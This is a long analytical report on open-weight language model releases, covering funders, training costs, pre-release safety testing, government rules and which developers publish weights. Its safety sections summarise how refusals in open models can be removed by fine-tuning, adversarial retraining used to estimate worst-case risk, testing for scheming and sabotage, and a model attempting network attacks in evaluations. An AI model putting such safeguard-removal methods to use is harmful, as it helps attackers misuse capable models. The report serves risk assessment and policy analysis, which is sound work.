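EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3. The largest model they built in that effort was GPT-NeoX-20B, which they trained on donated chips. Their most lasting contribution is probably Pythia, a set of much smaller models released in April 2023. EleutherAI trained each on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers could watch an ability develop during training. The group is now a nonprofit institute that focuses on research and openly licensed data.

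BigScience was a year-long workshop of about a thousand researchers, organised by the company Hugging Face. France gave it about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. The workshop produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human languages. Lambert puts it first in a list of fully open models important to research. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3 and was about as large, but it was generally no better in English. The workshop then ended, and no larger version of BLOOM followed.

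Ai2, founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, has lasted longer because it has a permanent funder. It has published the OLMo models since February 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of up to 32 billion weights trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models of the same maximum size with added reasoning, and enough of the data is available to trace a model's answers back to its training text. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released its newest language models, Olmicro, a set of five smaller models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, as a modern replacement for Pythia.

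Marin, a project of Open Athena, a nonprofit chaired by David Siegel, has grown. In summer 2025 one full-time engineer kept its 32-billion-weight model running on spare Google chips (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). A year later the team had ten full-time staff and began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The first stage of training, on 18 trillion tokens, finished on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). That was nearly four weeks ahead of the announced date.

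Anyone could follow the training run live, and the team published its prediction of the result beforehand. A developer that works this way has nothing important left to withhold at the end except the weights.

### Why they publish

State research institutes and nonprofits have almost no model revenue, so they lose little by giving a model away. They also benefit from other scientists' work on their models, which companies value less. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to study where a model's reasoning comes from.

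Sponsors often fund these organizations specifically to produce open models. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, reports that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are backing a $152 million, five-year project at Ai2 to build open models for science, so Ai2 could hardly use that money to sell access to a closed one. Eric Xing, who founded MBZUAI's institute, also had a political aim, telling Reuters that the release should show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive" (The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026)).

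A developer can serve the public without releasing everything. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

Chip suppliers also gain from free models and have sponsored several. AMD helped with the first OLMo, according to the acknowledgements in *OLMo* (2024). Google supplied chips for Marin 32B, and Nvidia is paying for half of Ai2's science project. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing time for Marin 535B (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)). That gift is philanthropy rather than company spending, but the money comes from Nvidia's success.

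### Why they fall behind

A shortage of chips is only part of the explanation. By the estimate above, Apertus took slightly more compute to train than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than five months later. Yet Apertus scored far below Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5.

Some of the difference comes from design. Apertus uses all 70 billion weights for every token, whereas Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion, so Moonshot could get more ability from the same amount of computing. Apertus also had to divide its effort among many languages and exclude text its makers felt they had no right to use. The problem of rights is worse for developers that publish their data. EleutherAI's best-known dataset contained pirated books, and the dataset's main host took it down in 2023 after a complaint.

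The later stages of training are another weak point. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and other new labs buy theirs from brokers or pay large engineering teams. Marin built its own open version instead. Marin estimates that Snowball, its first model from that work, was nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size.

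Nonprofits struggle to keep the people they train to build large models, some of whom leave for richer employers. Ali Farhadi left as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026 to work on frontier models. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board has to ask whether charitable money is best spent trying to keep up. GeekWire reported that Microsoft then hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and the researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Ai2 still had about 200 people when Farhadi left, so it can go on doing research.

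### What a frontier institute would cost

Public and charitable funders put more money into open models in 2025 and 2026 than before, though little of it would pay for a frontier model.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | $152 million over five years | Open models for science |
| Ai2 | Google | About $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits | Climate projections |
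| Swiss AI Initiative | Swiss federal universities' board | 20 million francs for 2025–2028, besides computer time | Research including Apertus |
| OpenEuroLLM | European Union and partners | €37.4 million from February 2025 | Open models for European languages |
| Current AI | Governments, foundations and companies | $400 million pledged in February 2025 | AI in the public interest, mostly not model training |

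Google's $5 million grant to Ai2 will not pay for a language model (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The Ai2 science project comes to about $30 million a year.

That is enough for a single training run. At the chip prices assumed earlier, renting the chips to train K2-Horizon's largest model would cost about $3 million, and Apertus about $9 million. Matching the largest Chinese open models would cost more. Suppose the final run needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $28 million, and that a year's experiments, failed runs and data generation bring the total computing bill to ten times that, or $280 million. With 300 people at $500,000 each, the institute would cost about $430 million a year. The multiplier and the salaries are guesses, and Moonshot may well spend less.

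Matching the closed leaders would cost much more. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million, and the same multiplier gives $7 billion a year before salaries. Grok 4 is also a 2025 model, and the largest training run has been growing more than fourfold a year, much faster than chips get cheaper. A fixed five-year grant would therefore pay for steadily less competitive models, which is roughly what happened with Falcon.

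Money is therefore not an absolute barrier for a rich state. Abu Dhabi could easily afford the $430 million institute and perhaps the $7 billion one. It has preferred to invest in companies, and its fund MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which keep their best models closed. The research council behind Falcon pledged $300 million to a Falcon Foundation in 2024, while Gulf investors as a group have put about fifty times that amount into OpenAI and Anthropic.

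### Would a state that paid so much still publish?

State institutes usually release their models, but none has yet had a frontier model, so this may not predict whether they would release a frontier one. The closest evidence comes from institutes that restricted a model they thought was valuable.

The Technology Innovation Institute first released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence that required users to pay 10% of any revenue above $1 million they earned from it. Within days, it switched to Apache 2.0 and dropped the requirement. It tightened the terms again for the larger Falcon 180B, requiring companies to get its permission to sell hosted access. BigScience also restricted BLOOM, but for ethical reasons, with a licence that banned certain harmful uses. All three models were still free to download.

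In June 2023 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory described an InternLM model with 104 billion parameters that beat ChatGPT on several Chinese exams. It released versions with 7 billion and 20 billion parameters but, like Google with Gemini, never published the weights of its best model. The laboratory had built that model with SenseTime, a company that sells AI, so it may have withheld the weights for commercial reasons.

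A government with a frontier model would also have a motive for secrecy that companies mostly lack, because a model unusually good at finding software flaws is worth more to an intelligence service if rivals don't have it. Prestige and diplomacy favour publishing the weights. For a state a little behind the leaders, they probably outweigh secrecy, because similar abilities are available elsewhere. For a state in the lead, the balance could easily reverse. An institute costing $430 million a year would therefore be more likely to release its weights than one costing $7 billion.

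A government can reduce this uncertainty by setting the terms before anyone knows how good the model will be. South Korea did something like this in August 2025. It chose five company-led teams to build national models with public chips and data, and expected them to release the models openly. By January 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had each published the weights of a large model, the biggest with 519 billion parameters. None was at the frontier, so South Korea hasn't yet had to decide whether to hold a team to those terms if its model is worth keeping private.

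## Safety tests and government rules as limits on release

As far as is publicly known, no developer has cancelled a near-frontier open release because the model failed a safety test, and no government has blocked one. Safety concerns have still delayed several releases by days or weeks, and they led Moonshot to leave hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The law has had less visible effect so far.

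### What result would stop a release

Developers mostly test for a few severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, and AI systems that escape human control. They also have to decide whether to judge a model against a fixed level of danger or by whether it adds anything to what people can already download.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, sets a fixed limit on the risk of deploying a model. In one of its threat scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. Testers rate the model's risk before Meta adds safeguards. The rating is "high" if deploying the model could contribute substantially to any of the scenarios, and Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate".

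Those safeguards can include filters on Meta's own servers if the model is closed, but if it is open they have to keep working on an attacker's computer. A high rating should therefore stop an open release in practice, unless Meta can remove the dangerous ability from the model. The top rating, "critical", depends partly on whether safeguards can control the risk in the planned form of release, so the same model could rate critical if Meta intends to publish the weights and only high if it doesn't.

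In October, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds for release. Meta tested the model under a framework with a newer name, so the thresholds may have changed since April. It put results in the model card but published the weights before its full evaluation report was ready. Meta had written a detailed report for the closed model, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Publishing the report before the weights matters more for an open model, because once the weights are out, an outsider who finds a mistake in the report can no longer prevent the release.

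### Testing a model that users will retrain

A developer can't rely on an open model's refusals, because users can train them away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. An attacker can get the model itself to write the harmful examples needed to undo its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Some methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but researchers have defeated leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

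Attackers may not need to retrain a model to misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a network. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

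Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made a version of the model as dangerous as it could to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training gpt-oss on biology tasks with web access and on hacking exercises. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss offered at most a small increase in biological ability over other open models.

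A High result would have counted strongly against releasing gpt-oss. Two days after that release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High for biology as a precaution. By the standard it used for gpt-oss, OpenAI would have had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to withhold GPT-5's weights.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes a similar process for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, including harmful requests in 17 languages, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and these did no better than existing open models on dangerous tasks.

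| | Muse Spark Open | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Fixed threat scenarios | OpenAI's "High" level, then other open models | Other open models |
| How the developer allowed for misuse | April framework calls for tests before safeguards | Trained the model on dangerous tasks | Trained the model to stop refusing |
| Result that would count against release | High or critical risk that safeguards can't reduce | High ability after retraining | Material added risk |
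| Reported outcome | Met the thresholds | Below High | No material added risk |

OpenAI's retraining was the more demanding test because training a model on dangerous tasks also measures the abilities an attacker could add. Testing a model that has stopped refusing measures only the abilities it already has. Thinking Machines has not yet published the conditions under which it would stop a release, so it is hard to tell how bad a test result would have to be.

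Comparing a model only with existing open models also lets small increases in capability add up. Suppose the rule lets each release score up to two points above the best downloadable model on a hacking test. After ten releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher. Meta's scenarios partly avoid this problem because their baseline is a world without frontier AI, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model doesn't automatically make Meta's acceptable.

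### Moonshot's missing hacking data

Since safeguards are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the environments where it practised tasks, but kept general coding material. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

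Moonshot used its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws to measure the effect. The scores for the two older and rival models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

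The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Without this modest reduction, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test instead of coming second. So the cuts may have kept Moonshot from giving the public a new level of hacking ability, even though the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Removing training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer can leave out. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone could also retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and probably recover some of the lost points.

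Zhipu made the opposite choice ten weeks earlier when it deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu argued that this would help defenders, and its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by then. An incident at Hugging Face gives this argument some support. When the company was investigating a breach, guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

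### Releases that developers delayed or withheld

Several developers have held weights back and given safety as the reason.

| Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Full weights came out nine months after the announcement in 2019 |
| Llama 2, 34-billion-weight version | Meta | Held back in July 2023 for lack of time to test it |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Delayed by about three weeks in July 2025 for more tests |
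| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | Previewed in July 2026, with weights to follow after testing |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Weights held for two weeks from 14 August 2026 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | A planned week of outside testing in November 2026 |

The withheld version of Llama 2 comes closest to a permanent refusal. Meta never published it as a general model, but released a coding model built on it a month after the other versions came out. Those versions included the larger 70-billion-weight model, so withholding the smaller one didn't keep a new ability from the public.

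Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights is the clearest recent example of a delayed release because Zhipu tied it to a measured skill. The delay gave its security partners a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights, although two weeks is short for organisations that update their software slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 64 days, much longer than Zhipu's delay, so delays like this hardly change when the public gets an ability.

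Closed developers also give safety reasons for withholding weights, as Wang did for Meta's most advanced models. These cases are harder to judge because publishing them would also cost these companies money. Other cases may have gone unreported, since a developer that drops a planned release has little reason to announce it.

### The July 2026 argument over open weights

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 set off a dispute in the United States about Chinese open models. Reports suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using them. On 24 July, twenty-five companies signed Nvidia's open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights.

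OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were not on the letter's first list of signatories but signed over the weekend, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Signing didn't commit anyone to publish a model, and OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed.

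Amodei wrote for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority through AI, a risk that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second was that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing to stop such attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

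Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones.

He also disputed the letter's view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

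A testing rule like this could still effectively ban some open releases. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally good at designing a virus. The closed model's developer can pass by monitoring users and blocking requests, but the open model's developer can't do this once the weights are out. Amodei wanted tests to settle whether open models can be made safe, and pointed to research on training dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model that a developer could leave out. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

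Critics have warned that safety rules for open models could protect the closed labs' business. Five days before Amodei's post, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, was among those warning of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. After the post, the law firm Mishcon de Reya made a milder argument in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It found the concerns about hacking credible but thought restrictions might favour large companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

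Anthropic would gain from some of what Amodei proposed. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. But he opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a ban on American companies using cheap Chinese models. The claim about biology also needs an answer, regardless of who benefits from it.

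### A framework written with an open developer

In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, under its international name Z.ai, published the risk management framework that Tse and colleagues wrote. It covers only open models near the frontier and sorts them into three zones:

- *Green*: the risk is acceptable even if someone retrains the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights.
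- *Yellow*: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved users.
- *Red*: the model crosses a line for severe harm, so the developer suspends the release.

Testers place a model in a tier by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining and how well society could cope. The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. Under the framework, a model should also get more testing as it approaches or passes the most capable closed models, including an outside audit if it passes them. An earlier report, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), also proposed using tiers to decide how open a model should be.

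The framework matters because a developer with a record of releasing the weights of its flagship models helped write it, and might have to withhold a model under its rules. But it is voluntary and relies on a "holistic judgment", with no test score at which an open model moves from yellow to red. It presents GLM-5.3's staged release as good practice but doesn't specify what result would have kept those weights private.

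A staged release also protects people only while the stages last. If it always ends with a public download, a yellow rating delays the risk and gives defenders some time, but anyone can eventually download the model, just as with a green rating.

### American rules

The July proposals mostly concerned the use of Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List in 2025, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions. The article says a listing would effectively ban Americans from accessing the labs' models without a licence. That seems too strong, because the list mainly restricts exports to listed companies. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face, an American company, could still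 use Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a lab, though it is unclear whether downloading a free file would count as doing business. Neither measure would prohibit a Chinese developer from publishing, but losing American users would make publishing less rewarding. By early December the US government had not adopted a general ban.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Forkast identifies it as order 14409 and gives 1 August as the framework's deadline. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the result works like one.

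Lawfare's main evidence comes from closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let the company restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Anthropic order worked because the company could switch the models off. The government can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded, so it would have to act before publication. That gives an American developer planning an open release a reason to consult the government early. Export rules have generally exempted technology freely available to the public, but it is less clear what happens if an official objects the week before a release. The June order has not stopped American open releases in general, since Meta and Amazon published large models after it.

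### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to Baptista, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and would restrict exports of tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The draft would apply to Chinese exporters, not foreign users.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or paid interfaces.

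Weights that a lab posts for the first time were not public beforehand, so the exemption might not cover them. A first release might then need a licence if the model falls under one of the listed technologies, and officials could use the licence to delay or refuse publication. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

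Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking data a week after the draft rules came out. A week is too short to retrain a model of that size, so the draft can't have caused the decision, though Moonshot may have expected something like it. It published the weights on schedule on 4 November. If the final rules keep the ban on malware technology, Chinese labs will have both a legal and a safety reason to remove hacking data.

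### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, whether its weights are open or closed. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers below that threshold are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but must still meet its copyright requirements and summarise their training data.

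By the compute estimates given earlier, the first Inkling and Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.8 model are probably above the threshold, while Kimi K2.5 was below it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is capable enough. Its guidelines don't treat a licence that puts conditions on commercial use as open source, so Kimi K3's terms probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption even if the model were small enough.

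The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It doesn't forbid publishing weights, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. A recall would stop official downloads and commercial hosting in Europe, but it could not remove private copies.

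According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it if the changes significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk. A company could therefore take on legal duties by retraining an open model, though a criminal who does the same is unlikely to report it.

A developer can also respond to EU rules by not licensing a model there. Meta withheld the rights to Llama 3.2's image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, while publishing the weights elsewhere. A rule in one market may therefore reduce lawful use there without reducing the number of near-frontier releases.

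| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on Chinese open models | Use | American companies | Discussed, not adopted |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing directly; seeks access before release | Developers that take part | In force, voluntary |
| US export controls on models | Export, and in practice access | American developers | Used on two closed models in June |
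| China's draft controls | Export, possibly including first publication | Chinese developers and other exporters | Draft, with registration required meanwhile |
| EU AI Act | Conditions on publishing in the EU | Developers offering models there, and some that modify them | In force |

### Do developers release less as models grow more dangerous?

Open models have narrowed their gap with frontier models in hacking skill. The gap should have widened if developers had become more reluctant to release weights as their models got better at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute put the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

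In Epoch AI's figures for 2026, open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking and about four months in general ability. Caution could explain some of that difference. So could weaker training, or the limits closed developers place on who can use their best hacking models, which make those models harder to distil.

The behaviour of individual labs changed more than these averages show. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July with safeguards that failed to stop it from attempting attacks, then removed hacking data from its successor's training set. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June and held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. Alibaba removed attack data from Qwen4-Max's training set and also kept the model's weights closed, though it had commercial reasons for keeping them closed. So far, open developers have responded to greater danger by changing or delaying a model more often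 than by withholding it.

This record covers only a limited range of danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the developers most likely to reach a new level of risk first, and they already keep their flagship models closed for commercial reasons. An open developer that follows them by a few months can always point to a more dangerous model that already exists. The public hasn't yet seen what such a developer would do if its own tests found that its model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

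Moonshot's stated aim allows a lot of risk because it refers to the absolute frontier, which includes closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without breaking its own rule, as long as some closed model was better.

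## What predicts release, and how many likely releasers there are

In the twelve months to early December 2026, fourteen of nineteen developers at or near the frontier published the weights of a flagship model. The five that didn't are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are American, and three of them are the only developers within three months of the lead, so it is hard to tell whether country or rank better predicts release.

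### The record in one table

The table covers the sixteen developers within twelve months of the frontier (the fifteen ranked in October, plus Thinking Machines) and three that are about a year or more behind. "Flagship" means the developer published the weights of what was then its most capable model, even if it has since launched a better closed model. Only general-purpose language models count.

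| Developer | Type | Country | Main income | Control | Behind the frontier | Published in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | US | AI | Investors and a trust | Leader | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Startup | US | AI | Investors and a foundation | Under 3 months | Nothing |
| Google | Big technology firm | US | Advertising | Founders | Under 3 months | Lesser model |
| Meta | Big technology firm | US | Advertising | Founder | 3–6 months | Lesser models |
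| Moonshot | Chinese lab | China | AI | Founders and investors | 3–6 months | Flagship |
| Amazon | Big technology firm | US | Retail, cloud | Investors | 3–6 months | Flagship |
| SpaceXAI | Startup | US | Rockets, satellites | Founder | 6–12 months | Nothing confirmed |
| Alibaba | Chinese lab | China | Retail, cloud | Investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| DeepSeek | Chinese lab | China | Hedge fund | Founder | 6–12 months | Flagship |
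| Zhipu | Chinese lab | China | AI | Founders and investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| Xiaomi | Chinese lab | China | Phones | Founder | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| Ant Group | Chinese lab | China | Payments | Investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| MiniMax | Chinese lab | China | AI | Founders and investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| StepFun | Chinese lab | China | AI | Founders and investors | 6–12 months | Flagship, probably |
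| Mistral | Startup | France | AI | Founders and investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| Thinking Machines | Startup | US | AI | Founders and investors | 6–12 months | Flagship |
| Reflection | Startup | US | AI | Founders and investors | About a year | Flagship |
| MBZUAI | State institute | UAE | State funding | State | About a year | Flagship |
| Nvidia | Big technology firm | US | Chips | Investors | Over a year | Flagship |

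Xiaomi is included because of MiMo V2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked it joint best open-weight model in April with Kimi K2.6, at 54 points against 60 for GPT-5.5. Ant Group and MiniMax are included because of Ling 2.5 1T and MiniMax M2.5, which Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists, both from February.

StepFun is the least certain case. It published Step 3.5 Flash in February and has since previewed Step 5, but it is unclear whether it will release the Step 5 weights. Alibaba is also a borderline case. It seems to have kept a September update of Qwen3.8 Max closed, two months before it launched Qwen4-Max. That update scored 34 on the October leaderboard, yet Artificial Analysis named a model with 32 points as the best open one.

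The control column lists founders by themselves only where they clearly have the final say. Private companies rarely publish their voting agreements, so a founder may have full control at some of the companies listed as mixed.

### Which predictor fits best

A simple way to compare predictors is to turn each into a yes-or-no rule and count how many of the nineteen cases it gets right. Guessing that every developer releases the weights of its flagship model is right in fourteen cases, so a useful predictor has to be right in more than fourteen.

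| Predictor | Share that published a flagship | Cases the best simple rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 19 | 14 |
| Type | Chinese labs 8 of 8, startups 3 of 6, big technology firms 2 of 4, state institutes 1 of 1 | 14 |
| Main income | AI 7 of 9, another business 6 of 9, state 1 of 1 | 14 |
| Country | China 8 of 8, US 4 of 9, elsewhere 2 of 2 | 15 |
| Control | Founders alone 2 of 5, others 12 of 14 | 15 |
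| Rank | Within three months of the lead 0 of 3, further behind 14 of 16 | 17 |

Rank predicts release best and is wrong only for Meta and SpaceXAI. Adding a company's main source of income doesn't improve the prediction, which fits the earlier finding that a company with plenty of other income may release its flagship model's weights or withhold them.

However, the lead depends on which developers are counted. Tencent, ByteDance and Microsoft are left out because their current models have no score on the October leaderboard. If all three are counted as keeping their flagships closed, as their records suggest, rank is right in 17 of 22 cases and country in 16. The count of Chinese developers that release their flagships would go from eight of eight to eight of ten.

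Which developers count as leaders also depends on the test. 林 reported the rankings for the week of 16–22 November from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic took the top ten places overall, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest Chinese model, came 22nd. Meta's fourth place would make it one of the leaders, so its closed flagship would fit the rule. But OpenAI had no model in the top ten, so it would become an exception.

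With only nineteen cases and so many possible combinations of factors, some rule will always fit them all by luck. For this reason, nobody should trust the rule "closed if within three months of the lead, or American and controlled by its founders", even though it gets every case right.

### Enterprise sellers and transparency

One might expect companies that sell mainly to businesses to be more open than those that sell to consumers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grouped thirteen companies as enterprise-focused, consumer-focused or hybrid, and scored each on 100 indicators of what it discloses, such as its data sources, computing and the effects of its models. The average score was about 41.

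The four enterprise-focused companies (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were considerably more transparent than the rest, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. But enterprise focus was a weak predictor of whether a company released weights. Two of the four, IBM and AI21, had flagship models with open weights at the time, compared with three of the other nine companies.

Those three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30, while IBM and AI21 averaged 81. A developer can publish its weights and say almost nothing about how it made them. Writer was among the three top scorers even though its flagship model is closed.

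The grouping may still help explain Amazon, whose business customers asked for weights they could run themselves. But Amazon had the same customers when it kept its Nova models closed.

### What nineteen cases cannot separate

Every developer within three months of the lead is American, so there is no evidence yet on whether a Chinese lab would keep publishing its weights once it took the lead.

Country and rank could easily both predict whether a developer releases its flagship's weights, but neither pattern is strong evidence by itself. Among developers three to twelve months behind, where both countries are represented, all eight Chinese labs released their flagship's weights and two of the four American developers did. If the two that didn't were picked at random from those twelve, both would be American about 9% of the time. Within the United States, none of the three leaders released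 their flagship's weights, compared with four of the other six developers. If the five that didn't were picked at random from those nine, they would include all three leaders about 12% of the time.

The cases aren't independent either. Chinese labs have the same government, face the same chip controls and watch the same rivals, so eight of them provide less evidence than eight unrelated companies would.

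Björkegren found the same overlap in a larger sample of 47 releases, where closed models tended to be nearer the frontier and Chinese labs tended to release their weights. That sample also left out Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax because they had made smaller releases for English-speaking users.

### Developers that switched

Looking at the same developer before and after it changes its release policy gives a better comparison, because its country stays the same and its owner usually does too. The table lists ten such changes. If rank and revenue matter, we would expect developers to stop releasing weights after they rise in rank or start selling their models, and to start releasing them after they fall behind or while they have little to sell.

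| Developer | Change to its best models | Rank beforehand | Own model sales beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, 2020 | Moving into the lead | Starting |
| Mistral | Closed, December 2023 | Rising | Starting |
| xAI | Closed, after March 2024 | Rising | Growing |
| Meta | Closed, April 2026 | Little change | Planned |
| Alibaba | Closed, November 2026 | Rising on some tests | Unclear |
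| Baidu | Opened, June 2025 | Behind DeepSeek | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Opened, July 2025 | Behind DeepSeek | Small |
| Mistral | Opened, December 2025 | Well behind | Growing |
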